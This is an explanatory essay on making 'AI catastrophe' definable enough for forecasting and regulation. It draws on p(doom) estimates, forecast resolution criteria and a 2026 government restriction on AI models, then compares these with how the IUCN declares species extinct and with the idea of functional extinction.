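# Defining AI catastrophe precisely enough to forecast and regulate

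## What makes a forecast about AI catastrophe answerable

"AI catastrophe" is a loose term for outcomes in which artificial intelligence does harm on the scale of a whole civilisation. People use it for human extinction, the death of a large part of humanity, and futures in which people survive but no longer control what happens to them. Researchers and company heads estimate its probability, and legislators have begun to attach legal duties to it. Both uses require a definition. Forecasters need written conditions, called resolution criteria, to judge afterwards whether the outcome occurred, and companies need to know beforehand what triggers their legal duties.

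The lack of a shared definition became very public in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the post had more than 150 million views two days later. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), publicly agreed, replying, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (Fox LA, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*).

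Reporters set that number beside others. Most of the statements below come from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

| Who | Probability | Event | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | none, only "could" | AI kills "us all" | end of the decade |
| Evan Hubinger | over 10% | AI kills all humans | within the next decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel-winning AI researcher | 10–20% | human extinction | no date reported |
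| Elon Musk | up to 20% | "the risk" | no date reported |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | no date reported |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI board member | none | permanent loss of control, after which "most people could die" | no date; applies if someone builds superintelligence without more robust alignment |

Only Hubinger's row has an event, a probability and a date. Hinton, Musk and Amodei may be forecasting different outcomes even though they seem to roughly agree, because many futures could go really, really badly with nearly everyone still alive.

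### p(doom) and what it leaves open

Such numbers are usually called p(doom), short for "the probability of doom". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains it as a best guess at the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, roughly the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The article adds that some people mean literal extinction, and others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. It gives Hinton's 10–20% as a p(doom), while the other Axios article gives it as a probability of extinction.

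A person's p(doom) depends heavily on which event they count as doom. If doom means extinction, it excludes a takeover in which nobody died, and also an AI that killed nearly everybody but kept a few thousand people alive. Somebody could consistently put takeover at 40%, the death of most people at 15% and extinction at 5%, and could honestly give any of the three as their p(doom).

Unclear dates cause similar trouble. Hubinger endorsed Coxon's post, but "the end of the decade" and "within the next decade" are different windows. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over the ten years from September 2026 would come to about 4.4% by the end of 2030, or 3.4% by the end of 2029, and "the end of the decade" could mean either. Nobody in the dispute thinks the risk is that even, which makes the conversion harder. Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum post *There's a new chart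 template that is better than "P(doom)"* noticed a larger mismatch, with some people inheriting a window that runs to 2100 and many others assuming ten years or less. A person who expects today's methods to stall, but expects later AI to be hard to control, may sincerely give a high number for the century and a low one for 2030.

A forecast should also state what it assumes. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports Hubinger's figure as the chance "without proper safeguards", but Hubinger did not include that condition in the sentence where he gave the figure. According to GDN Online, Hubinger rated the risk from existing models as low and worried about AI that improves itself, so the 10% also depends on whether such AI arrives. One commenter on the forum post proposed splitting p(doom) into the probability of AGI (AI that matches people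 across most tasks) and the probability of doom given AGI. This split is useful because two people can give the same p(doom) and disagree about nearly everything relevant to policy. Someone who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within the decade, and a 50% chance of killing everyone if it does, arrives at 10%. So does someone who is certain AGI will arrive and gives it a 10% chance of killing everyone.

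Another commenter objected that p(doom) is not conditional on anything people do about the risk, so it sounds like a constant of physics. That seems right to me about how people quote the number, though a forecaster can include expected human responses in an estimate, as long as the listener knows they are included.

The forum post argues for dropping the term, not only because it is ambiguous but also because opponents can easily dismiss a bare probability as made up, and because quoting a high one has become a way to signal membership in a subculture. The post recommends naming the exact class of events when talking to people who are comfortable with probability, and using ordinary language ("It's risky") with everyone else. Opponents who dismiss these estimates can cite Hinton, who Axios reports told CNN that anyone who makes them is "just making a wild guess".

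But ordinary language has a poor record in forecasting. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) notes that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, depending on context. A forecaster who said "might" can always claim afterwards that the event almost happened or is still coming. Coxon's "could" has the same weakness. The economist Ezra Karger, who studies forecasts of existential risk, argues in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that tracking forecasts over time shows how beliefs about risks, and about which policies might work, are changing. Karger's own study asked about extinction and lesser catastrophe separately.

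This argument works well for defined numbers but poorly for p(doom), because a listener who hears "20%" may well think the details are settled, while one who hears "I'm worried" knows the speaker has left them out.

### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysts use a thought experiment to check whether a forecast is answerable. *Decision Flexibility* describes a clairvoyant, a hypothetical person who can answer any unambiguous question of fact.

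The test for a forecasting question is whether a clairvoyant who knew every fact about the future could answer it without asking what you meant. The clairvoyant could say how the next coin flip will land, but not whether to bet on horses instead.

A clairvoyant could not answer "Will things go really, really badly?" without first asking what counts as "badly". "Will AI kill all humans by 8 September 2036?" is much better, because the clairvoyant can count the living, but "kill" is still ambiguous. For example, it is unclear whether AI has done the killing if a group of people releases a virus they designed with an AI's help. "Will humanity permanently lose control of superintelligence?" needs several rounds of clarification, starting with what control consists of.

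A question can pass the clairvoyant test and still be unusable in practice, because a human judge, unlike the clairvoyant, needs data and would not be alive to confirm human extinction. A list of precise questions about AI also covers only the dangers its writers have already imagined. *Decision Flexibility* (2013) contrasts the clairvoyant with a psychic, who can answer an open-ended question such as whether anything strange will happen during the coin flip. The psychic might reply that your opponent will have a heart attack while the coin is in the air, which nobody would have thought to ask about.

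### The parts of a question

To be answerable by human judges, a question needs an event, a threshold for how much of it counts, a time window, a causal test for AI's part in it, a data source, a resolver (the person, panel or data source that applies the criteria) and a rule for borderline cases. Some of these requirements are also standard outside AI risk. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) instructs AI forecasting agents to identify the event, the measurement source and the resolution date before doing anything else, and warns that "A forecast of the wrong quantity scores zero however sound the reasoning."

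An exercise from Stanford (2025) comes close to a complete question about AI harm. Groups judge the claim that before 1 January 2030 there will be at least one incident in which an autonomous AI causes harm costing over $1 billion, without deliberate human guidance of its actions. The claim includes an event, a threshold, a deadline and a causal test. But it doesn't specify who would calculate the cost, and the method they chose could decide the answer. If a trading agent loses $1.2 billion and rival firms gain the same amount, the harm could be counted as $1.2 billion or as close to nothing. It is also unclear whether an operator who told the agent to "be aggressive" gave it deliberate guidance. The exercise sensibly allows groups to revise the wording.

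Some question writers let a panel decide the answer when a question is hard to resolve. *Long list of AI questions* includes one on whether AI will generate the designs behind at least 15% of patents granted in the US, and leaves the answer to the "best estimate" of a resolution council. A council can handle cases that nobody foresaw, but forecasters must then predict how it will decide as well as what will happen.

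### A worked example: the directive of 12 June 2026

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which it questions repeatedly, alongside superforecasters, who are generalists with top records in past forecasting tournaments. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the US, the UK or the EU would restrict "the initial public release of an AI system" on "safety grounds".

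Two days after the survey closed, the US government seemed to do what the question described. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an export-control order barring every foreign national from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by switching both off for all customers. The institute ruled that the order did not count because it came after the models' release. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* dates Fable 5's public release to 9 June, so the answer depended on a three-day gap between the release and the order.

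Run the order through the parts of the question and more loose ends appear:

- The actor is clear enough. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports.
- The grounds are less clear. The government cited national security and, by Anthropic's account, gave no specifics. Anthropic understood the worry to be a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Whether national security falls under "safety grounds" is a decision for the resolver.
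- Mythos 5 had reached only a small number of trusted organisations. One could argue that its *public* release had never happened. The better reading is probably that the order therefore blocked no public release, but a borderline rule would have to say so.
- The order did not last. Users had Fable 5 back on 1 July, and a question with no minimum duration would treat a delay of that length like a permanent ban.

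A second case followed within two weeks. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners and delayed the wider release at the government's request, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. The timing fits the question because the request came before release, whereas Anthropic's order came after. But it is unclear whether OpenAI was compelled, since it received a request rather than an order.

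The institute's decision not to count the June order as a yes was fair to the forecasters, though it can look pedantic because a government had just stepped in against a powerful model. Those who expected a late date had argued that governments typically regulate deployment and use, not publication. The order fitted that pattern, so counting it would have penalised these forecasters for a correct argument.

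### Forecasting targets and policy triggers

The same directive shows the difference between two uses of a definition. A forecasting target is an event that either happens by the deadline or does not. A policy trigger is a level of harm or risk at which a power or duty to act begins, and to be useful it has to take effect before the catastrophe. In June the government acted although no catastrophe had occurred, and Anthropic said it knew of no jailbreak of concern that had led to a harmful result.

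Anthropic and the Center for AI Safety disagreed about the threshold for government intervention. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by the leading developers, and called for a clear statutory process "grounded in technical facts". The Center for AI Safety answered that Anthropic had judged the version without safeguards too dangerous to publish, so an easy way around the safeguards could give a government reason to intervene.

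Triggers can also be set at probabilities low enough that a forecaster would say "probably not". A 10% chance of extinction means that extinction is unlikely, but as Axios observes, almost nobody would board a plane at those odds. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) put 98 statements to 166 experts, who generally agreed that different purposes should have different types of threshold. They disagreed about what role to give training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Compute is easy to measure in advance but only indirectly related to actual harm.

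### Ease of judging against validity

Forecasting questions involve the same trade-off. A question that is easier to judge may leave out more of the feared outcome, which lowers its validity, the degree to which it captures what people care about. In Edge's *A Short Course in Superforecasting, Class III* (2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock said that tournament questions must be rigorously resolvable and therefore "micro", though the issues behind them are "macro". The US intelligence tournament that made superforecasters famous used questions on matters like the price of Brent crude.

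The institute's panel also uses measures that are easy to check but leave out some of the harm. Its cybercrime question uses losses reported to the FBI, which gives a clear figure but omits unreported losses. Its question about democratic decline counts how many of the ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit classes as authoritarian, though a country could lose much of its freedom without being classed that way. The panel measures catastrophe by death toll, which would miss a future in which everyone survives but has no say in what happens.

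In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out that the most relevant questions may take decades to resolve, by which time it may be too late to act on the answers. They recommend combining questions that are easy to resolve but of doubtful relevance with questions that are obviously relevant but hard to resolve. Some would be proxy questions, which resolve early and provide evidence about a distant outcome. For example, in 2015 experts nominated three early signs of a scenario in which AI upends white-collar work by 2040. They aimed for signs that would track the outcome closely and overlap little with one another. Forecasters can score themselves on each sign as it comes due. However, the link between the signs and the outcome began as what Karger and colleagues call informed observers' "hunches", and accuracy on the signs alone cannot establish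 it.

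## How conservation biologists declare a species extinct

A species is extinct when its last member dies, but conservation biologists have argued for decades about when to declare it extinct. They can expect to be alive to check whether a species has died out, unlike people who forecast human extinction. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which publishes the Red List of Threatened Species, decides which species count as extinct. By October 2025 it had assessed 172,620 species and listed 935 of them as extinct, according to Artensterben's *Slender-billed curlew* (2025).

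### From 50 years to reasonable doubt

The IUCN began listing species by their risk of extinction in the early 1960s. The convention then was to count a species as extinct once nobody had definitely found it in the wild for 50 years. Anyone who knew the date of the last record could apply this rule, but it was a poor test of extinction. Fifty years without a sighting is strong evidence of extinction for a conspicuous bird on a small island full of birdwatchers, but weak evidence for a burrowing frog in a forest that biologists have visited twice.

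*Three decades of classifying threatened species* (Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues, 2026) describes how the IUCN replaced its early lists with a more objective system. Georgina Mace led the work from 1987, hundreds of specialists tested the drafts, and the IUCN adopted the result in 1994. The new system replaced the fixed period with a standard of proof. A species is Extinct when there is "no reasonable doubt that the last individual has died", wording that IUCN (2024) still uses.

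That sentence combines a fact about the world with a rule about evidence. A clairvoyant would need only the fact, that the last individual has died. Human assessors need the rule as well, and the IUCN lets them presume extinction when exhaustive surveys have failed to find a single individual. An exhaustive survey must cover:

- all the habitat where the species lived or might be expected to live, throughout its historical range;
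- the right times of day, seasons and years, since a daytime search says little about a nocturnal animal;
- a period that suits the species' life cycle and form. A plant whose seeds can lie dormant for a decade needs a longer search than a bird that sings every spring.

These requirements are sensible, but they don't specify how much searching is enough. *IUCN extinction criteria*, by IMERSS, an ecological research group that studies local extinctions, notes that "exhaustive", "expected" and "appropriate" are hard to turn into thresholds of evidence. Two assessors could agree on every fact about a search and still disagree about whether it was exhaustive.

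The categories for threatened species look much more precise. A species can qualify as Critically Endangered, the highest of these categories, if it has fewer than 50 mature individuals, or if its population has fallen by at least 80% over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer. IUCN accepts that such thresholds are subjective, because they divide a continuous scale of risk. Extinction, by contrast, always means zero individuals, and cases differ in how strong the evidence is. This is probably the main reason the Extinct category had no numerical criteria for so long. Such criteria would have had to measure how sure the assessors were, and they had no agreed way to calculate that.

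Assessors had no formula, so they relied on judgement. Current Conservation's *Understanding how experts classify species as extinct* describes a study in which IUCN assessors chose between several scenarios, a method borrowed from marketing. The assessors gave most weight to the availability of data, the time since the last sighting and the decline of the population. The weight they gave to the availability of data also depended on their experience with the Red List, so the choice of resolver may affect the answer.

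### Extinct in the Wild and Possibly Extinct

Two further labels cover species that are neither clearly surviving nor clearly extinct. One is Extinct in the Wild, which applies when a species' only known survivors live in captivity or cultivation, or in a naturalised population well outside their past range. IUCN also does not count the last free-ranging animals as wild if they would die out within ten years unless people supplied most of their food. Plants and fungi can qualify even with no growing individuals, if stored seeds or spores survive and there are proven methods for restoring the species from them.

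The category records a loss but allows for the species' return. After a reintroduction, assessors must wait at least five years before they move the species to a lower category, or longer if the new population has not yet produced viable offspring.

In 2008, the IUCN introduced the tag "Possibly Extinct" for Critically Endangered species that are probably extinct but might have surviving individuals. A tagged species officially remains Critically Endangered, so conservationists still have a reason to protect it. Researchers who count extinctions can include it among the probable losses.

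The 2019 edition of the *Red List Guidelines* lists evidence for and against a species being extinct. The evidence for extinction includes a well-documented decline, a severe threat such as an introduced predator, a vulnerable trait such as flightlessness in birds, and adequate surveys that failed to find the species. Factors that count against extinction include poor fieldwork, a species that is hard to detect, convincing local reports, and surviving habitat. Assessors should preferably review each tagged species every five years.

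To carry the tag, a species must meet one of the criteria for Critically Endangered, but a species that vanished long ago from a large area may meet none of the criteria on recent decline or range. Assessors then list it under the criteria for very small populations, which require fewer than 250 or fewer than 50 mature individuals, depending on the criterion. They can't know whether the population is that small, but the *Red List Guidelines* call it a reasonable assumption for a species that may have no individuals left.

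### Solow's sighting test

Palaeobiologists had already used the spacing of fossil finds to estimate when species died out. *Inferring Extinction Year using a Bayesian Approach* credits the statistician Andrew Solow with first applying the idea in conservation biology, in 1993. Solow's test uses only the dates of sightings.

Suppose a record runs for T years and contains n sightings, the last of them in year t. Assume for the moment that the species is still alive and that people come across it at a constant average rate, with each sighting independent of the others. Any given sighting is then equally likely to fall anywhere in the record, so the chance that it falls in the first t years is t/T. For nobody to have seen the species since year t, all n sightings must fall in those years, and the chance of that is

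(t/T)ⁿ

A species might have eight sightings in a 60-year record, the last in year 40. If it still survives, the chance of no sightings in the final 20 years is (40/60)⁸, or about 0.04. This is below 0.05, the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

The formula also shows a flaw in the 50-year convention, which ignored how often people had seen a species before the sightings stopped. If people saw a species eight times in 40 years and then not at all for 50, the chance that a living species would go unseen that long is (40/90)⁸, or about 0.0015. If they saw it only twice in those 40 years, the chance is (40/90)², or about 0.2. The convention would have declared the species extinct in both cases.

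*A simple Bayesian method of inferring extinction* (Alroy, 2014) explains that tests of this kind give the chance of not having seen a species lately if it is still alive, but people want to know the chance that it is extinct, given that nobody has seen it. The 0.04 therefore does not mean that the species has a 4% chance of being alive and a 96% chance of being extinct.

### From a silence to a probability of extinction

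Estimating the probability that a species is extinct also requires a prior probability of extinction and a description of what the sighting record would look like if the species were extinct. Solow's paper gives a Bayesian version of the test. IMERSS's *Solow calculation (Prior I)* describes it as a Bayes factor, a ratio that compares how well two hypotheses predict the same data.

The first hypothesis, as in the original test, is that the species survived. The second is that it died out at some unknown moment during the record, with every moment equally likely. The sighting rate is also unknown.

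1. If the species is alive, the chance that the last of the n sightings falls in one particular year t is about n·tⁿ⁻¹/Tⁿ. With the numbers above, that is about 0.8%.
2. If the species died out in year E, the same reasoning applies to a record that effectively stops at E, so the chance is about n·tⁿ⁻¹/Eⁿ. It is zero if E comes before t, since nobody sees a species after it has gone. Averaged over every possible E in the 60 years, the chance is about 1.8%.
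3. Dividing the first result by the second gives the Bayes factor in favour of survival, which simplifies to (n − 1)/[(T/t)ⁿ⁻¹ − 1]. Here it is 7/(1.5⁷ − 1), or about 0.44.

The record therefore favours extinction by about 2.3 to 1. Someone who began at even odds should now think extinction is about 70% likely, well below 96%.

Part of the gap arises because the 0.04 covers every silence of 20 years *or more*, including records in which the last sighting came in year 5, which would be far stronger evidence of extinction than the actual record. The Bayes factor uses only the silence that occurred. The rest of the gap arises because the original test leaves out the rival hypothesis, that the species went extinct at an unknown date. Under that hypothesis, a last sighting in year 40 is not especially likely either, because it could easily have come in year 15 or year 55, so a silence that would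 be surprising if the species were alive can still be only modest evidence that it is extinct.

The 70% also depends heavily on starting from even odds. An assessor who began with a 10% probability of extinction would end at about 20% on the same record, and one who began at 90% would end at about 95%. Alroy's *On a conservative Bayesian method of inferring extinction* fixes the prior at 50% for every species, which avoids arguments about the starting point but ignores what assessors know about the threats to each species.

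*Non homogeneous Poisson process* notes that the assumption of a constant sighting rate is also often unrealistic, which led Solow to devise another test for declining populations. People see a species less often as it becomes rarer, so a long gap between sightings is weaker evidence of extinction. Search effort matters just as much, because if biologists believe a species is gone and stop looking, the gap grows without adding any evidence. *Inferring species extinction from sighting data* describes later models that allow for search effort and doubtful sightings, but *Bayesian updating to estimate extinction from sequential observation data* warns that different models can produce contradictory probabilities of extinction.

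### Threats, records and surveys

In 2017 a group of conservation scientists published three linked papers that included the evidence Solow's test leaves out. The first two estimate the probability that a species is extinct, written P(E), from separate bodies of evidence, and the third covers how to use the estimate. The IUCN added the approach to its guidelines in 2019.

*Inferring extinctions I* (2017), by David Keith and colleagues, estimates P(E), the probability that a species is extinct, from the threats it faced. Experts first draw an argument map, a diagram of the reasons for believing the species extinct, the objections, and the sources for each. They then estimate the probability that the threats were severe and prolonged enough to wipe out the species in a given place, and the probability that those threats reached everywhere the species lived. Multiplying the two gives P(E).

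If an island bird disappeared after rats arrived, and rats have eliminated similar birds elsewhere, experts might put the probability that the rats caused local extinction at 0.95. If the bird might also have nested on a rocky islet that the rats never reached, they might put the probability that the rats covered its whole range at 0.8. Multiplying the two gives a probability of extinction, P(E), of 0.76. Several experts make these estimates separately and give upper and lower bounds. They must ignore the time since the last sighting, so that their answer can be compared with one based on sightings without counting the same evidence twice.

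The companion model, by Thompson and colleagues, works through the history of records and searches year by year. For each record, assessors estimate the probability that the observer identified the species correctly, so a blurred photograph counts for less than a specimen. The *Red List Guidelines* ask for three estimates about each unsuccessful survey:

- the proportion of the species' habitat that it covered;
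- the chance that searchers would have recorded the species in that area if it was there;
- the chance that they would have identified it correctly.

These numbers make "exhaustive" more precise. A survey that covers 60% of the habitat, with a 50% chance of recording the species there and a 90% chance of identifying it once recorded, has a 27% chance of finding a species that is still alive and a 73% chance of missing it. Ten independent surveys of the same quality would all miss it about 4% of the time.

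Independence matters a lot here. If all ten expeditions search the same accessible 60% of the forest, and the last survivors live in the other 40%, a hundred more searches of the same area would not find them. Records can also depend on one another. The *Red List Guidelines* suggest that a publicised sighting may bias less experienced observers, or make them more likely to claim a sighting of their own.

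### Where the cut-offs fall

Under the method the IUCN adopted in 2019, assessors should consider a species Possibly Extinct if P(E) is at least 0.5 but below 0.9, and Extinct if P(E) is 0.9 or more. By these cut-offs, the 70% from Solow's Bayesian calculation would make the example species Possibly Extinct. An assessor who misread the 0.04 as a 96% chance of extinction would list the species as Extinct.

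The cut-offs are simple to apply when the two models agree. If they disagree and their uncertainty ranges are about equally wide, assessors should use the lower P(E), so a species is listed as Extinct only if both models give at least 0.9. If one model has a much narrower range, assessors may give it more weight, using either the reciprocal of the range (1/range) or its complement (1 − range).

That choice can determine the outcome. Suppose P(E) is 0.95 based on the threats, with bounds of 0.85 and 0.99, but 0.80 based on the records and surveys, with bounds of 0.40 and 0.95.

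| Rule for combining the models | P(E) | Listing |
|---|---|---|
| Use the lower estimate | 0.80 | Possibly Extinct |
| Weight by 1/range | 0.92 | Extinct |
| Weight by 1 − range | 0.898 | Possibly Extinct |

The evidence is identical in each row. The example is deliberately close to the boundary, but so are many disputed species, and these are the cases numerical cut-offs are meant to settle. The *Red List Guidelines* describe the cut-offs as guidelines rather than rules, so assessors can depart from them, which makes the system more flexible but somewhat harder to predict.

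Stuart Butchart and colleagues tried the approach on birds in *Which bird species have gone extinct?* (2018). They applied six methods, including the rule of taking the lower estimate, to 61 species that were confirmed or potential extinctions. They used a range of thresholds for each method and compared the results with the species' existing Red List categories. The comparison is useful, but it only shows how well a method reproduces experts' earlier conclusions, which may be wrong because nobody knows the true status of a disputed bird. Butchart and colleagues also judged that the methods gave some species too low a probability of extinction.

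Birds are also an easy case because so many people watch them. The IUCN's cut-offs have had only small trials on amphibians and invertebrates, and Akçakaya and colleagues write in their 2026 review that the methods still need improvement before assessors can use them on a wider range of species.

### Declaring too early and declaring too late

The Cebu flowerpecker, a small forest bird from the Philippine island of Cebu, is the standard example of why biologists should not declare a species extinct too soon. By the early 1950s at the latest, people considered it extinct because they presumed that none of its forest remained. Ornithologists found it again in 1992, after 86 years without a record. In the terms of the threats model, people had misjudged coverage. Deforestation was certainly severe enough to eliminate the bird, but it had not reached every patch of forest.

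Conservationists call wrongly declaring a species extinct the Romeo error. Romeo kills himself because he wrongly believes Juliet is dead, and his death leads to hers. Similarly, a false declaration can end the protection and funding that were keeping a species alive, and so cause its extinction. Akçakaya, Keith and colleagues (2017), in *Inferring extinctions III*, add that scientists lose credibility when a species they have declared extinct turns up again.

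Waiting to declare a species extinct can also waste money that could have helped one that might still recover, and a list that includes only well-proven cases undercounts extinctions. The *Red List Guidelines* say that the Red List probably underestimates recent extinctions significantly, even among birds.

The slender-billed curlew, a wading bird that bred in western Siberia and wintered around the Mediterranean, shows how long a declaration can take. The last confirmed sighting was at Merja Zerga in Morocco on 25 February 1995, and the IUCN declared the species extinct on 10 October 2025 (CMS, *Slender-billed Curlew Officially Declared Extinct*, 2025). Part of the difficulty was deciding which sightings to believe. British authorities accepted a sighting in Northumberland in May 1998, which made the last accepted sighting three years more recent, but they reversed the decision after further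 scrutiny (Rare Bird Alert, *Slender-billed Curlew Declared Extinct*).

BirdLife International's *Slender-billed Curlew (Numenius tenuirostris)* records a public consultation in 2025, when people still disagreed about whether the species was extinct. One commenter said the assessors had ignored a flock of 11 birds in the Netherlands in 2013 and another bird there in 2020. BirdLife replied that it had examined the photographs and identified the birds as Eurasian curlews. A contributor from Iran pointed to more than 40 coastal wetlands, many of them poorly surveyed, where a slender-billed curlew could be overlooked among similar birds. Another contributor accepted the evidence for extinction but proposed a "Probably Extinct" category in which a species would stay for perhaps 20 years. Others cited a survey across the whole range in 2010–11 that had found none. BirdLife kept its recommendation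 to list the species as Extinct.

The disagreement in that exchange was about photographs, survey coverage and how long to wait, not about what "extinct" means. The old convention would have avoided the argument but got both birds wrong. Under that convention, the flowerpecker would have counted as extinct from the mid-1950s, and the curlew would not have counted as extinct until 2045.

A 30-year delay is not unusual. The same update declared the Christmas Island shrew extinct, although the Small Mammal Specialist Group's *The latest ups and downs on the Red List* (2025) gives 1985 as the year of its last confirmed record. Down To Earth mentions a relative of ebony that nobody had recorded since the 1850s. Artensterben's *2026* (2026) reports that many of the 15 animals newly listed as extinct on 9 July 2026 disappeared decades ago. Anyone writing a forecasting question about how many species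 "go extinct" in a given year would therefore need to specify whether to count species that died out that year or species declared extinct that year, because the two counts could have almost no species in common.

To partly correct the undercount, the IUCN recommends that researchers add up P(E) across all species instead of counting those above a cut-off. If a species has no P(E), they can use the average for similar species or, failing that, 0.95 if it is listed as Extinct and 0.70 if it is tagged Possibly Extinct. A group with ten Extinct species and 20 Possibly Extinct ones would then have an estimated 23.5 extinctions, compared with ten if only confirmed cases were counted. This works well for statistics, but it can't settle whether to keep funding a particular reserve, which is a yes-or-no decision.

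The right probability cut-off for declaring a species extinct depends on how much harm each error would do. Akçakaya and colleagues weigh the harms of wrong listings and the benefits of correct ones across three outcomes (extinct, possibly extinct and extant). A simpler version has two options, declaring the species extinct or waiting. Let A be the harm from declaring a living species extinct and B the harm from failing to declare an extinct one. If p is the probability that the species is extinct, declaring has an expected harm of (1 − p) × A, and waiting has an expected harm of p × B. Declaring is better when p exceeds A/(A + B). If a false declaration is nine times as harmful as a missed one, the cut-off is 0.9.

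That ratio will not suit every species. A false declaration does little practical damage to a snail that nobody was protecting, but it could be fatal for a parrot that depends on a guarded reserve. The IUCN has a good reason to use the same cut-offs for both, since it wants its categories to be comparable, but some decisions will then be too cautious and others not cautious enough. If the ratio were reversed, so that a missed catastrophe was nine times as bad as a false alarm, the same formula would put the cut-off at 0.1. Policy triggers set at low probabilities rest on this arithmetic.

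## Functional extinction and thresholds above zero

A population may lose its ability to sustain itself, or become too small to have much effect on the plants and animals around it, long before its last member dies. Biologists call both conditions functional extinction. The shared name causes confusion because the two conditions need different measurements and either can occur without the other.

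### Two conditions with one name

The last two known northern white rhinos, Najin and Fatu, are a mother and daughter in Kenya. The last male died in 2018, and neither female can carry a pregnancy. The subspecies still has living members, but it is functionally extinct in the viability sense, meaning it can no longer sustain itself.

A population is functionally extinct in the ecological sense when it no longer plays its role in the ecosystem. *Ecological extinction of native prey of a carnivore assemblage in Argentine Patagonia* (Novaro, Funes and Walker, 2000) examined what pumas, foxes, skunks and small wild cats ate on rangeland in north-western Patagonia between 1989 and 1994. Native species made up only 6% of the biomass of potential prey, and about the same share of what the predators ate. The predators lived mostly on hares, red deer and carrion from introduced species. Novaro and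 colleagues concluded that guanacos (wild relatives of the llama) and rheas (large flightless birds) were ecologically extinct as prey in the study area, and probably throughout Argentine Patagonia.

That last step went too far. In *The ecological role of native and introduced species*, Zanón Martínez, Travaini and colleagues (2012) analysed 282 puma droppings from five sites in Santa Cruz, the southernmost mainland province. At four of the sites, native prey made up more than 60% of the biomass pumas ate. Guanacos lived there at about 4.7 per square kilometre, compared with 0.67 in the north-west. The species has lost much of its former range and density, as Moscardi, Vilariño and colleagues (2024) describe in *Changes in guanaco distribution from Late Holocene to present times*, but it is not close to global extinction.

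The fifth site, Perito Moreno National Park, is harder to classify. Native prey made up about 24% of the biomass pumas ate there, four times the figure from the north-west but well under half the figure from the other southern sites. Hares made up the rest. Whether native prey is functionally extinct in the park depends on a threshold that neither study set. It also depends on which of its ecological roles counts, since Novaro and colleagues looked at guanacos as food for predators and said the other ecological effects of their scarcity were unknown.

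The rhinos are functionally extinct in the ecological sense too, because two animals are too few to graze a savanna. Pines show the difference between the two senses more clearly. Red-cockaded woodpeckers in the south-eastern United States dig their nest holes in pines. *Assessing ecological function in the context of species recovery* (Akçakaya, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) reports that a forest must include trees at least 80 years old for the woodpeckers to nest there. A young forest full of seedlings is therefore viable but useless to the woodpeckers, while a stand of old pines that produced no seedlings could house them for decades as it died out.

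### The koala claim of 2019

In May 2019 the Australian Koala Foundation, a conservation charity, said it believed there were "no more than 80,000 koalas in Australia" and that the species was functionally extinct. In the same statement, the foundation called on the prime minister to enact a Koala Protection Act, according to PolitiFact's *No, koalas are not functionally extinct*. The claim spread around the world that November, as bushfires burned koala habitat.

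The foundation gave a number of koalas but no threshold, and readers could not tell which sense of "functionally extinct" it meant. Adams-Hosking (2019), in *Koalas may be 'functionally extinct'*, listed three possible meanings: the species no longer plays a significant role in its ecosystem, it is no longer viable, or it still breeds but suffers from inbreeding that threatens its future. Parsons (2019), in *Koalas Are Now 'Functionally' Extinct*, gave the ecological meaning in one sentence and the viability meaning in the next, as if they were the same. Even National Geographic's *No, koalas aren't 'functionally extinct'—yet*, which rejected the claim, joined these two meanings with "or" in a single definition.

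Scientists disputed that koalas were functionally extinct in any sense of the term. In the University of Sydney's *Koalas are not 'functionally extinct' but they are in danger* (2019), the ecologist Mathew Crowther denied that koalas were too few to contribute to their ecosystem, too few to recover, or too genetically uniform to survive. The ecologist Diana Fisher, quoted in Snopes' *Are Koalas 'Functionally Extinct' Due to Bushfires in Australia?*, also rejected the ecological sense but noted that many populations were falling sharply.

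They disputed the number as well. Adams-Hosking cites a panel of 15 experts who in 2016 estimated the koala population at 329,000, with a range from 144,000 to 605,000. Even the bottom of that range is nearly twice the foundation's figure. But agreeing on a count would not have ended the argument. The IUCN lists a species as Vulnerable on population size alone if it has fewer than 1,000 mature individuals, and 80,000 koalas would be far above that.

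The claim that koalas were functionally extinct may have been true in some places. The same panel estimated population losses of 53% in Queensland but only 3% in South Australia, and some southern populations were so dense that scientists called them overabundant. Studies had found reduced genetic variation on the Koala Coast near Brisbane. Adams-Hosking thought it would take a "gargantuan effort" to check whether each scattered population was functionally extinct, so it seems nobody had done so before the announcement.

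Valentina Mella, a koala researcher at the University of Sydney, worried that "functionally extinct" implied there was no value in conserving koalas, though the foundation had wanted to encourage conservation. Readers have a reason to give up if they take the phrase to mean "doomed" rather than "too scarce to play its usual role", which is a reason to help the population grow.

### Population viability and quasi-extinction

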